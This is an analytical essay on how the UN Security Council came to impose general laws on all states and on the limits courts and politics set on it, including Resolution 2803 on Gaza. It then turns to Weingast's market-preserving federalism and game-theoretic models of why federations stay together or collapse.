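After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council settled the border between Iraq and Kuwait and set up a commission to pay Iraq's victims out of its oil revenue. In 1993 and 1994 it created criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, both now closed, and obliged every state to cooperate with them. The Charter has no provision for criminal courts, but a treaty would have taken years, and the governments whose officials were under suspicion could have refused to sign. Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that all these new functions still served to restore order after a particular conflict.

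### Laws for every state

The UN Security Council dropped that link to a particular conflict seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it adopted *Resolution 1373* (2001). The resolution treats any act of international terrorism as a threat to peace, so its duties apply everywhere and cover both past and future attacks. Many of its financial rules came from a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism, which only four states had joined by then. Other states had been free to stay out of the treaty, but the Council's unanimous vote bound them to those rules.

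The next step came after a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed for selling nuclear technology to several countries. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly bind governments, and in *Resolution 1540* (2004) the Security Council set out to keep these weapons from everyone else. Ten years later the Council addressed the problem of people leaving home to fight for the Islamic State and similar groups. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Council that more than 13,000 fighters from over 80 countries had joined two such groups.

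| Resolution | What every state must enact or set up |
|---|---|
| 1373 (2001) | Crimes of financing, planning, preparing and supporting terrorist acts, with sentences to match; powers to freeze the assets of those involved without delay; controls on borders and identity papers |
| 1540 (2004) | Laws forbidding any non-state actor to make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to help others do so; systems to account for and guard related materials; export and border controls with penalties |
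| 2178 (2014) | Serious crimes of traveling abroad for terrorism or terrorist training, and of paying for or organizing such travel; a bar on entry and transit by suspected foreign fighters, except a state's own nationals and permanent residents |
| 2396 (2017) | Systems to collect and analyze airline passenger records; watch lists of known and suspected terrorists; collection of biometric data such as fingerprints and facial images |

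Under Article 25, members are bound by what the Council "decides" but normally not by what it "calls upon" them to do. In 2014 it only called on states to obtain passenger lists from airlines. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2396* (2017) made this an order and extended it to fuller booking records. Statewatch's *PNR for all* (2018) describes the result as worldwide surveillance of air travel. In the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017), the American delegate welcomed the fact that all countries and "not just a few" would now build such systems. Neither the request nor the order had an end date, which makes this a fairly pure example of the ratchet of authority.

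The resolutions leave governments some choice. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" laws but lets each state follow its own procedures. Resolution 1373 requires states to punish terrorism but doesn't define it, so each government could choose its own definition. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that passed or revised counterterrorism laws in the decade after 2001, many with definitions broad enough to cover peaceful dissent. Some of those governments would have passed such laws anyway, but they could now say that the Council required them. An order from the center can thus strengthen national governments at the expense of their citizens' freedom.

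### Whether the Charter allows it

Critics argue that UN members gave the Council police powers but no power to legislate. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi made the general case in *The Police in the Temple* (1995), before the Council had begun to legislate. He argued that the Charter's founders gave the Council the task of keeping order and left questions of justice to the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that Resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers because Chapter VII lets it respond to specific situations but not impose general duties of unlimited duration.

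The Charter gives them some support. Under Article 13, the General Assembly is to encourage the development of international law, but only through recommendations. Under Article 26, the Council is to draw up plans for regulating armaments "to be submitted to the Members", which suggests that members could reject them.

Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, accepts that the Council now legislates, by imposing general duties that cover an indefinite number of cases, and argues that the UN Charter allows this. Article 39 does not require a threat to come from a particular country. Article 41 lists measures, such as trade bans, that the Council's orders "may include", so the Council can order others. But Talmon thinks the Council can legislate only about threats to peace, and only as far as necessary, which makes lawmaking an exceptional step for when treaties would come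 too late. He also thinks its laws must reflect the general will of the members, because the Council acts on their behalf and relies on them to carry the laws out.

Talmon seems to be right about the Charter's text. If the Council may order every state to stop trading with Iraq, it is hard to see why it may not also order them to stop people from funding al-Qaeda. Article 26 poses a difficulty for Resolution 1540, but that resolution deals with private groups and expressly preserves states' rights under the weapons treaties. The critics are more persuasive about the argument's consequences. The Council's power is defined by a purpose, like the EU's power over its internal market, and many things can endanger peace. Talmon's limits would restrain a Council that wanted to respect them, but in most cases he leaves the Council itself to apply them.

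His condition about the general will got an early test. Before the vote on Resolution 1540, the Council held an open debate in which India said it would not accept outside norms on matters for its own parliament. Pakistan denied that fifteen states could legislate for the rest, then voted for the resolution after changes to the draft. The Council has since kept its general lawmaking mostly to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Politics may explain this limit better than law does. In 2021 twelve members backed a resolution treating climate change as a security risk, but Russia vetoed it.

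### Two courts that reviewed the Council

The Charter gives no court the power to strike down the Council's decisions. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities in prison camps, nevertheless argued that the Council had no right to create the tribunal trying him. The trial judges thought they could not examine the question. In October 1995 the tribunal's appeals chamber held that they could, because any court must be able to decide whether it has jurisdiction.

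The appeal judges said that the Council is not above the law, and that finding a threat to peace is a political judgment that must stay within the UN's purposes and principles. They upheld the tribunal as a measure that Article 41 allows but does not list. The ruling was safe for the Council, since the judges owed their posts to the decision they were reviewing. They also said that the UN had no legislature able to make law directly binding on states, a position that became harder to defend six years later.

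The Court of Justice of the European Union did more to restrain the Security Council, in the case of the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Kadi on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. States had to freeze the assets of everyone on the list, and the EU did so by regulation. Kadi had no hearing and did not see the evidence. A lower EU court held that it could check the freeze only against peremptory norms, the few rules of international law that no treaty can override.

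In September 2008 the Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi. It said it was reviewing the EU's act, not the Council's, and that no treaty could displace the fundamental rights on which the EU's legal order rests. The Court gave the EU three months to correct the breach. The EU kept Kadi on its list and lost again in 2010 and 2013. The Council's order still bound every member state in legal theory, but in practice the Court had made it unenforceable across the EU unless the Council's procedures improved.

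The Council improved its procedures in 2009, when it created an ombudsperson to hear requests from people who wanted to come off the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless every member of the committee objects or one of them takes the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012. The Court of Justice had pushed the Council much as the German court had once pushed the Court of Justice over fundamental rights. Gordon's *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* treats such European rulings as support for the charge that the Council had overreached. The gains were narrow, because the ombudsperson does not cover the Council's other sanctions lists and *Kadi* did not change the general duty to criminalize terrorist financing and freeze terrorist assets.

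### Governing Gaza through a board

The UN Security Council extended its reach in another direction with *Resolution 2803* (2025), which endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza and welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, as the territory's "transitional administration". The board may supervise a committee of Palestinian administrators, rebuild the territory, manage movement in and out, and take on "any such additional tasks as may be necessary", which resembles the last clause in the US Constitution's list of Congress's powers. The Council also authorized a stabilization force to use "all necessary measures", including to disarm Hamas. Both authorizations run until the end of 2027. The resolution only calls upon other states to contribute people, equipment and money, so it is not legislation in Talmon's sense.

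Resolution 2803's legal basis is deliberately unclear. The text finds that the situation "threatens the regional peace", which is not quite Article 39's wording, and it omits the usual statement that the Council is acting under Chapter VII. Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025) attributes this to a country in the region that did not want such a clear precedent nearby. The paper still concludes that Chapter VII must apply, because nothing else in the Charter lets the Council authorize force.

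The Council voted 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025), China called the text vague about the board and the force, and Sierra Leone said the Council could not suspend or put conditions on the Palestinians' right to a state. Sierra Leone still voted in favor, as did several other critics who feared for the ceasefire.

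*The Security Council as Architect* (Southey, 2025) compares the plan with the UN administrations of Kosovo and East Timor in 1999. Those administrations answered to the secretary-general and the Council, whereas the Board of Peace is outside the UN. The East Timorese had already voted for independence, but nobody consulted the people of Gaza about the plan. The lawyer Ralph Wilde went further and told Middle East Eye that the authorization is void because self-determination is a peremptory norm that binds even the Council. His argument is serious, but no court can rule on it unless the General Assembly asks the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

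The objection about control seems particularly strong. According to JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026), the charter that the board adopted in January 2026 names Trump as chairman with no fixed term and gives him approval of the board's decisions and the final say on what the charter means. The Council gets a written report every six months. It can refuse to renew the mandate in 2027, but withdrawing it sooner would require the United States to vote in favour or abstain.

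A year later, the board had governed very little. Its officials had wanted a force of 20,000, but by July 2026 Israel had approved only 200 troops for a trial deployment, according to JURIST. In November, Lee and Amiri (2026) reported in *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* that Israel was still keeping the Palestinian administrators out. The board blamed both Israel and Hamas, and Cornwell (2026) found in *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas* that disarmament, withdrawal and reconstruction had effectively stalled. Some 1.36 million people, about 65 percent of the population, were living in tents and makeshift shelters, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

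On 29 November Israel agreed to admit a first contingent but gave no date. Its foreign minister said the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda, according to *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (Lee and Magdy, 2026). The Council had authorized the force to use all necessary measures, but the force still could not enter without the consent of the army that controlled the territory.

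### What holds the Council back

Any permanent member can use its veto to stop the Council from acting against itself or a state it protects. The veto does not protect the other 188 members once the five agree, as they did on every resolution in the table. It also makes old decisions hard to undo, because repealing a measure with no end date takes a new resolution, which any of the five can block. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. The experts had to stop work, but the sanctions have no end date and stayed in force, with nobody checking for the Council whether states applied them.

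A more general restraint is that the Council relies on governments to carry out its resolutions. Every member sent it at least one report on Resolution 1373 within about two years. Resolution 1540 asked for first reports by October 2004, and the committee that oversees it had received them from 129 states by April 2006, 176 by 2016 and 185 by 2022. That is an impressive total for a body with no army, but it took eighteen years, and reporting is the easiest of the duties. The committee's reviews have found gaps in national laws, which cover biological weapons less well than nuclear and chemical ones. Some governments lack the staff to write and enforce export controls, a difficulty noted in the resolution, and a country with no weapons industry may reasonably have more urgent priorities.

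The Council has not punished any state merely for failing to pass the laws that these two resolutions require. Much of the pressure over terrorist finance has come from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publishes a "gray list" of countries with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that a listing reduces the flow of capital into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Foreign banks are therefore harder for a government to ignore than a Council committee.

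The Council's military means have grown only through troops that governments lend it. The number of UN peacekeepers rose roughly tenfold between 1990 and 2015, to more than 100,000, and has fallen since. All of them serve in national contingents that their governments can withdraw. Hobbes would have expected laws from a body without its own troops to be worthless, but much of Resolution 1373 has had an effect because it gave governments powers that many of them wanted. His view better fits the Council's plan for Gaza, which required armed parties to give up positions they were able to hold.

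## Protecting markets from a center strong enough to confiscate

The Security Council cannot seize anyone's property by itself because it has no police or tax collectors, but a center that has them can. The political scientist Barry Weingast sees this as the basic political problem of a market economy. People won't invest much unless a government enforces contracts and stops theft, but a government strong enough to do that is also strong enough to take what they earn. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), he proposes market-preserving federalism, in which the units run economic policy and the center cannot take that power back.

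### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose a company can build a factory for $100 million and expects it to bring in $130 million. The center promises to take only $10 million in tax, which would leave a profit of $20 million. Once the factory is built, the center can collect the $10 million or seize everything, and its promise changes neither amount. If the company thinks the chance of losing everything is more than one in six, it should expect to lose money on average. It will then not build, and the center will not get even the $10 million.

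The company can believe the promise if the center would lose more than the extra $120 million by breaking it. Breaking it might lead to a lost election, a revolt, or provinces refusing to hand over taxes. A ruler who expects to govern for decades may also want to keep a good reputation with investors. In *Federalism, Chinese Style*, Weingast, Qian and Montinola doubt that reputation is enough by itself. A government close to bankruptcy needs money immediately, and a new leader may want to punish those who did well under the last one. A government can also take wealth without seizing the factory, through heavy taxes or by printing money.

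The same problem can block reforms that would make everyone richer. In *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform*, Weingast considers groups, such as farmers or managers of state companies, that could give up costly privileges in return for compensation. They would lose the privileges first, then depend on the government to keep paying when it might no longer need their support. He concludes that a commitment is credible only if the state can keep it and has an interest in doing so. A province that trades its own tax for a guaranteed grant takes the same risk.

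### The five conditions

*The Performance and Stability of Federalism, Mexican Style* (Weingast, 2003) lists the conditions a federation must meet to protect markets.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A hierarchy of governments, each with a defined scope | There is no federation, and no other level of government limits what the rulers can do |
| Units have primary control over their own economies | Units cannot adapt policy to local needs, and one bad rule can bind every firm in the country |
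| A common market, which the center polices | Units shut out competitors and can then exploit local firms and consumers |
| Hard budget constraints, meaning that nobody rescues a government that overspends | Units spend recklessly and leave others to pay |
| Durability, meaning that the center cannot alter this allocation of authority alone | The center can take over the units' powers, or control the units by threatening to |

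The units and the center need different restraints, because there are many units but only one center. A unit that overtaxes its firms may lose business to its neighbors if goods, people and capital can move. Trade barriers weaken that pressure, so the common market matters. The center has no competitor inside the country, so the theory relies on durability to restrain it.

Without hard budgets, state deficits can destabilize a national economy. Weingast cites Argentina in the late 1980s and Brazil in the late 1990s. Brazil's federal government took over state debts three times between 1989 and 1997, and each rescue gave the states more reason to expect another. The center needs a hard budget too, because otherwise it can print money to get around the limits on its authority.

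Weingast cites India, where the center could take over state governments, and Mexico, where it could remove governors, as examples of federalism that lacks durability. Such a center can influence a unit's decisions without using those powers often.

The common market also threatens the other conditions. Stopping units from erecting trade barriers requires a central power over trade. In the United States this was the commerce power, which Congress eventually used to regulate the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. In the EU it was the internal-market power. A federation therefore has to give its center the power that has done most to reduce the units' control over their economies, and then find a way to keep that power narrow.

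### England and the United States

Weingast argues that eighteenth-century England was federal in practice, although Parliament could legally abolish any local power. Charles II and James II had revoked many towns' charters to control whom the towns sent to Parliament, and the revolution of 1688 made another such attempt too dangerous. Local justices of the peace continued to administer most economic regulation. Where they ignored the old rules on apprenticeship and wages, new industries could grow, and firms in stricter places had to compete with them.

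This may well have helped, but the revolution of 1688 also gave Parliament firm control over the Crown's taxes and borrowing. Weingast himself had argued, in a 1989 article with the economist Douglass North, that this control made property and government debt safer. We cannot tell from one country's history how much of its growth came from each safeguard.

The nineteenth-century United States fits the theory better. The states made most economic policy, and the Supreme Court struck down many of their trade barriers, such as New York's steamboat monopoly in 1824. Weingast and colleagues think the common market could not have survived without the Court, because the states kept inventing new barriers. The states also faced hard budget constraints. In the early 1840s eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted on debts they had run up mainly for canals, railroads and banks. Congress refused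 to pay, and many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions.

In the United States, limits on the center lasted partly because free and slave states were balanced in the Senate, and later because the Supreme Court read the commerce power narrowly. While the balance lasted, it protected slaveholders' claims to own people. A center that can never confiscate property also cannot correct an unjust distribution of it. The abolition of slavery in 1865, almost entirely without compensation, was the largest seizure in American history of what the law had treated as property, and it happened only after the center had defeated the slave states in a war.

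The Court abandoned its narrow reading in 1937, and the country remained one of the richest in the world. Prosperity therefore does not require this kind of durability, at least where elections and independent courts also restrain the government. It could still help a country that lacks them.

### Federalism, Chinese style

When Weingast and colleagues wrote in 1994, China had no independent courts, secure private property or competitive national elections, yet its economy had grown by about 9 percent a year for fifteen years. They argued that decentralization had limited the central government, and that Western observers missed this because they were looking for democracy.

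From 1980, China's provinces made multi-year revenue contracts with Beijing. Some handed over a fixed share of what they collected, while others paid a set amount and kept the rest. Between 1988 and 1993, 19 of the 35 provinces and cities with such contracts could keep every extra yuan of local revenue, so their officials had good reason to want local businesses to grow.

Townships and villages also owned firms, but they could not print money to rescue them or keep out competitors. In 1989 about three million of these firms went bankrupt or merged into others, while the state bailed out nearly all of its own loss-making enterprises.

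Local governments also learned from each other. When Guangdong freed its prices, goods flowed in from a prefecture in neighboring Hunan, and the prefecture set up tax offices at the border to stop them. The two sides had started from similar economic conditions, but the Hunan prefecture fell behind. In 1988 Beijing let it adopt some of the same reforms. It removed the tax offices and soon collected more tax from the new trade than it had at the border.

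The best evidence for the durability of China's decentralization came after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. Conservatives in Beijing were at their strongest, and Premier Li Peng tried to take back control of investment and finance from the provinces. The governor of Guangdong refused, and many other governors followed, although the provinces had given way to similar demands in 1962 and 1981. Weingast and colleagues think a reversal had become too expensive because Beijing would have had to support the many people it put out of work. Some provinces had also deliberately left wealth with households and companies, where the center could not easily reach it.

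The system met the other conditions less well. Jiangxi province taxed pigs leaving for richer provinces, so its farmers raised far fewer. China had more than 120 car factories, each making only about 10,000 vehicles a year, that could survive only behind trade barriers. Provincial governments also had too much access to credit, which fed inflation. Weingast and colleagues wanted Beijing to control money and police the common market, but they warned against centralizing revenue for its own sake. They suggested that if the provinces were to send more money to Beijing, the provinces should get a formal body to constrain how it was spent.

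### Do the units have the right incentives?

Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman, in *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* (1997), doubt that competition gives local politicians the incentives that the theory assumes. A governor may gain more by protecting a large local employer than by attracting new companies, especially if the employer funds election campaigns and the benefits of growth would come after the governor left office. Mines and steel mills also can't move, so a local government can exploit their owners much as a center could. The five conditions limit what units can do to outsiders and how much they can borrow, but they don't determine whose support local leaders seek.

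Blanchard and Shleifer (2000), in *Federalism with and without Political Centralization*, make a related point by comparing China with Russia. Local governments in both countries had considerable power over business, but they helped new firms in China and obstructed them in Russia. In Blanchard and Shleifer's model, a local government chooses growth if

*p* × *a* × *y* > *b*

Here *y* is the extra revenue from growth, *a* is the share the local government keeps, and *b* is what its officials gain by killing growth, for example through bribes from existing firms that want no competitors. The ratio *p* is the officials' chance of staying in power if they foster growth, divided by their chance if they kill it.

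Suppose *y* is 10 and *b* is 6. A local government that keeps 80 percent of the revenue gets 8 from growth, so it will choose growth if the choice doesn't affect its hold on office. But if the old firms can halve its chance of staying in office, *p* falls to 0.5 and the left side falls to 4, so the government will protect them. A center that can dismiss obstructive officials and promote successful ones can raise *p* again.

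Blanchard and Shleifer report that Chinese provinces kept about 80 percent of extra revenue, while Russian local governments kept only about 10 percent. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese provinces were sharing revenue with Beijing and the Russian local governments with their regions. Blanchard and Shleifer put more weight on the center's power over whether governors kept their posts. China's Communist Party appointed and dismissed governors, whereas Russian governors had to win elections that Moscow could do little to influence. Blanchard and Shleifer conclude that federalism helped growth in China only because the party held the country together politically.

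A comparison of two countries can't settle the matter. Blanchard and Shleifer mention another possible explanation, that China began its reforms with fewer large industrial firms to capture local governments. Their account of Chinese officials also conflicts with that of Weingast and colleagues, who say that many officials in Guangdong no longer wanted promotion because lower posts offered more autonomy and money. Later studies disagree about whether officials were rewarded for growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders with faster-growing economies were more likely to be promoted. In 2012 Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no such reward among the party's top officials, whose rank depended more on factional ties, education and how much revenue their provinces collected.

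The argument also assumes that the center wants growth. Blanchard and Shleifer defend this assumption for countries leaving communism, arguing that old firms can capture a local government more easily than a national one. But a center can use the same power over local officials for other ends. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held national power for about seventy years under a nominally federal constitution, and Weingast explains how central control of money helped. A town that elected the opposition could lose funds and would still have a PRI government above it, so many people who disliked the party voted for it anyway. Mexico's income per head barely grew between 1980 and 2000. The system weakened after the country opened its economy, because places that could earn money from trade with the United States had less to fear from losing the center's support.

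Russia's central government grew stronger after 2000. In 2004 Vladimir Putin ended direct elections for governors, which gave Moscow much of the control that Blanchard and Shleifer had found missing. In the same period the government used enormous tax claims to break up Yukos, then one of Russia's largest oil companies, and a state company ended up with its main production unit. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague ruled in 2014 that this amounted to expropriation. The economy grew quickly for several years, though high oil prices explain much of that. A center strong enough to stop governors from preying on business could still prey on business itself, which is the problem Weingast started with.

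### Later evidence

A Hoover Institution essay says that the world's richest country has been a federation for most of the last four centuries, first the Dutch Republic, then England, then the United States. This claim depends on counting England as federal. The essay also lists India, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Russia as federations that did much worse, and attributes the difference to missing conditions. That is plausible, but the theory is rather hard to refute when the judgment about which conditions a country met comes after seeing how its economy did.

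The clearest evidence for hard budgets comes from comparisons across many countries. Rodden found in 2002 that large, lasting deficits occur where local governments depend on central grants and are free to borrow. Budgets stayed balanced over the long term where the center restricted borrowing, or where local governments had wide powers to tax as well as borrow. In *Reviving Leviathan* (2003), he found that decentralization went with smaller government when local governments raised their own taxes, and with larger government when they relied on grants or shared revenue. Making each government pay for its own decisions therefore seems to restrain spending, though federations as a group do not.

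The evidence on property is weaker, partly because researchers often have to use perceived corruption as a stand-in for how safely people can do business. Daniel Treisman found in 2000 that federations were more corrupt than unitary states. Two years later, Raymond Fisman and Roberta Gatti found less corruption where local governments accounted for a larger share of public spending. Both results could be true, since a unitary state can let its towns spend a great deal. Treisman reviewed the research in *The Architecture of Government* (2007) and concluded that it had established almost no general findings about the effects of decentralization.

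China was a harder test of the claim of durability. In January 1994, the month the working paper on Chinese federalism came out, Beijing replaced the revenue contracts with a national tax-sharing system. The central government's share of budget revenue rose from 22 percent in 1993 to 56 percent in 1994. Vice Premier Zhu Rongji had toured the provinces the previous autumn to negotiate with them one by one, and had promised that none would receive less than it had collected in 1993. Provinces rushed to collect more before the year ended to raise their guarantee, but they could not stop the change.

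Supporters of the theory can reasonably say that the reform supplied some of what China lacked. Beijing also took firmer control of credit, as they had recommended, and local governments still had reasons to compete for investment. The economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year for the next two decades. But that growth counts against the idea that the old contracts were essential. Beijing had also shown that it could rewrite the allocation when it chose, and the provinces got no formal body to constrain the center in return.

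The center later used its authority against private business. In July 2021 it ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become nonprofits and barred them from raising money on stock markets. Investors lost tens of billions of dollars, and no province offered the companies a refuge. Beijing said it wanted to reduce the burden on families, which was a real grievance. Still, competition among provinces gave investors no protection once the center cared enough about the matter.

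### Where durability comes from

The theory is supposed to explain how a center can commit itself to leaving property alone, but its durability condition assumes a very similar commitment, that the center will respect the units' authority. If people could trust the center to do that, they could probably trust it to respect property as well, and would have less need of the other four conditions. Otherwise, those conditions will last only until the center wants to change them. Writing durability into a constitution adds another promise, which also needs something to deter the center from breaking it.

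Federalism may still make the problem easier to solve. A factory owner can do little to punish a government, while a province has revenue, officials and often police, and can refuse to cooperate. The other conditions can also strengthen this defense once they are working, because a province that controls its economy and keeps its revenue is better able to resist. Guangdong was much better able to refuse in 1990 than in 1981. This explains how an arrangement might last, but not why a center would let the provinces grow strong. The defense also depends on the provinces acting together, which Zhu avoided by dealing with them separately.

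Weingast recognizes that officials need their own reasons to keep the federal rules. The political scientist William Riker thought national politicians would respect local powers if they needed local colleagues in the same party to win elections. Weingast objects that nobody has spelled out when this works, a gap that formal models of a center and its units are meant to fill. Party ties clearly didn't protect local powers in Mexico, where local politicians needed the national party far more than it needed them.

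## What keeps a federation from collapsing or being absorbed

A federation can fail because the center takes over its units or because the units stop cooperating. Eritrea entered a federation with Ethiopia in 1952 under a United Nations plan, with its own parliament and flag. Emperor Haile Selassie's government eroded Eritrea's autonomy and abolished it ten years later, and Eritrea became independent only after three decades of war. The West Indies Federation failed because its units left. Ten British colonies formed it in 1958 but gave it no power to levy income tax for its first five years. It collapsed before those five years were up because Jamaica's voters chose to leave in 1961 and Trinidad followed. A stronger central government might have saved the West Indies Federation, but Eritrea needed protection from a strong central government.

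### Riker's bargain

Riker's 1964 book *Federalism* argued that federations begin as bargains among political leaders with expansionist and military concerns, as Volden (2004) recounts in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*. Some leaders want a larger state but can't or won't conquer their neighbors, so they offer a federation instead. The neighbors accept because they fear an outside enemy or hope to share in a conquest. Canada's founders, for example, negotiated beside a United States that had just fought a civil war and had a huge army.

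Belgium doesn't fit this theory well. It changed from a unitary state into a federation by 1993 to settle disputes between Dutch and French speakers, with no enemy at its border and NATO's headquarters in its capital. Military pressure also doesn't reliably produce federations. Germany and Italy both unified through wars led by one strong state, but Prussia let most of the other German states keep their governments, while Piedmont imposed its own laws and officials on the rest of Italy. Daniel Ziblatt argues in *Structuring the State* (2006) that the German states could tax and keep order for a new union, whereas most of the Italian ones were collapsing and had little to bargain with. The theory is also hard to test, because nearly every state has had some neighbor to fear and historians can usually find a threat if they look for one.

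Critics have often rejected Riker's whole theory along with the military claim, which seems too hasty. His more general idea, that constitutional rules last only if particular politicians gain by keeping them, doesn't depend on the military claim, and most later work on the subject starts from it.

### Parties that tie the levels together

Riker explained why some federations stay decentralized mainly by looking at their political parties. If a national leader can choose the candidates for governor, governors will obey the leader even on matters the constitution reserves to them, as they did in Mexico under the PRI. In the United States, state parties and their voters choose the candidates, so a president has to work with governors and senators who owe the president little. Riker did not think federalism was especially valuable, because he concluded that it had little effect on policy apart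 from protecting racist policies in some states.

Loose parties can also endanger a federation. Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova (2004), in *Designing Federalism*, argue that clauses on secession or the supremacy of federal law do not enforce themselves. Politicians must have an interest in upholding them, so designers should pay as much attention to the election laws that shape parties as to the list of powers. They note that Czechoslovakia broke up although its ethnic and economic conflicts were arguably milder than those of some federations that survived.

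Czechoslovakia's parties help to explain why it broke up. By the election of June 1992, no major party had a serious following in both republics. Václav Klaus won in the Czech lands and Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia, and neither needed votes from the other's republic. They negotiated a separation within months and never held a referendum, although polls suggested that most people in both republics wanted to keep a common state. The Soviet constitution let republics leave, but the union held together for decades because one party chose the leaders of all of them. Once the republics held competitive elections in 1990, their leaders needed local voters more than they needed the party.

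To preserve a federation, a party system therefore has to make national and local politicians useful to each other without letting either command the other. Many party systems could fall between Mexico's and Czechoslovakia's, and nobody has shown where in that range a federation is safe.

### Free-riding, and a center to stop it

The fates of Eritrea and the West Indies correspond to what *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) calls the two fundamental dilemmas of federalism. One is how to keep the center from overwhelming the units. The other is how to keep the units from free-riding, or enjoying common goods such as defense while others pay. Solving either dilemma tends to make the other worse.

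The American states were free-riding under the Articles of Confederation. In 1786 Congress asked them for $3.8 million and, by the legal historian Calvin Johnson's count, received $663.

Units can free-ride on a union even when they like it and want the same things from it. Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, objects to theories that attribute the collapse of federations to diversity, because diversity is usually why people chose a federation. She is equally doubtful about theories based on loyalty, which don't explain where loyalty comes from or why it fades. In her model, all the governments have identical preferences but are still tempted to break the rules.

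Suppose each of two governments receives 0.6 for every government that keeps the rules, including itself, plus 1 if it breaks them. If both keep the rules, each gets 1.2. A government that cheats alone gets 1.6, and if both cheat, each gets only 1. In a single encounter, both will cheat. If they deal with each other indefinitely and a breach ends cooperation for good, a government that cheats gains 0.4 once and then loses 0.2 in every later period. Governments that care enough about the future will therefore keep the rules.

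Cooperation gets harder to sustain as the group grows. De Figueiredo and Weingast consider units that pay into a common pot and share the benefits equally. Suppose each dollar paid in produces $1.10 in benefits, and units value each period 0.9 times as much as the one before. Eleven units can then sustain cooperation by threatening to stop paying if any other unit stops, but twelve cannot. In a larger group, a unit that withholds its payment loses less in benefits, because the loss is spread across more units. Cooperation is harder still if the units can't see who has paid.

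The units may therefore create a center to collect contributions and fine those who don't pay. If each unit owes 1 and the center catches half of those who don't pay, any fine above 2 makes paying cheaper on average than not paying. But a center powerful enough to do this may also be able to keep the money.

### How much the units can make the center return

De Figueiredo and Weingast model this as a game that repeats indefinitely. In each period, every unit pays the center 1. The center keeps part of this and spends an amount *x* on common goods for the unit, which values them at θ*x*. θ is greater than 1 because some things are worth more when the center provides them. Something worth 1 next period is worth δ now, where δ is between 0 and 1. A unit can leave, but it then loses *c* once. This loss includes the effects of any force the center would use. They assume that the center collects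 *c* from a departing unit, for example because the unit pays to avoid an invasion.

A unit that stays gains or loses θ*x* − 1 in each period. Over all periods this is worth (θ*x* − 1)/(1 − δ), so the unit will stay as long as that is no worse than losing *c*. This gives the least the center can return without driving the unit out:

*x* ≥ (1 − *c*(1 − δ))/θ

The center keeps 1 − *x* from each unit per period, which is worth (1 − *x*)/(1 − δ) in total. If it keeps the whole payment instead, it gets 1 now and, when the unit leaves in the next period, an exit payment worth δ*c*. It will keep its side of the bargain only if that gives it less, which sets the most that units can demand:

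*x* ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + δ*c*)

Any *x* between these limits can last. With θ = 2 and δ = 0.9, the limits are as follows.

| Exit cost *c* | Least the center can return | Most the units can enforce | Unit's gain per period at that maximum | Maximum if the center collects nothing from a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |

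When leaving is free, the units can make the center return 90% of what it collects. At an exit cost of 5, they can make it return at most 45%, which is worth 0.9 to a unit that has paid 1. The unit loses 0.1 every period but stays, because those losses add up to only 1 over time and leaving costs 5. At an exit cost of 10, a unit may pay forever and get nothing back.

No unit would knowingly join on those terms, because in this example joining makes sense only if *c* is below about 4.4. A union in which *c* is 5 must have been formed by force or have become harder to leave after its members joined. The center has good reason to make leaving harder, since it can then keep more. The units may even help it, because an army that defends them better can also stop them from leaving. De Figueiredo and Weingast find that a center that designs the federation itself will take as much power as the units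 would have granted it, and sometimes more.

The result is very different if the center collects nothing when a unit leaves, as in a civil war that ends in stalemate. If the center then takes everything, it gains only the current payment, so the units can hold the center to 0.9 even when *c* is 5. The lower limit stays at 0.25, so a high exit cost still allows bad bargains but no longer rules out good ones. This protection ends when *c* rises above 10, because a unit would then rather pay forever and get nothing in return than leave, so its threat to leave isn't credible.

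Most of the harm in the original version therefore comes from assuming that the center profits when a unit leaves. This is a strong assumption, since wars of secession are usually expensive for both sides. But a center might gain by seizing property in the departing unit or making it take on a large share of the debt.

The formulas come from the 1997 draft. The journal article that followed, *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), is also about the trade-offs among the benefits of common goods, the center's power to punish and what members lose by leaving.

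### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

If leaving is free in the example, any amount from 0.5 to 0.9 can last, and the formulas don't determine which one the center will return. That depends on what the units expect from it and from each other. Suppose half the units regard anything below 0.8 as a breach, and the other half regard only amounts below 0.6 as one. The center can then return 0.7 and face resistance from only the first half.

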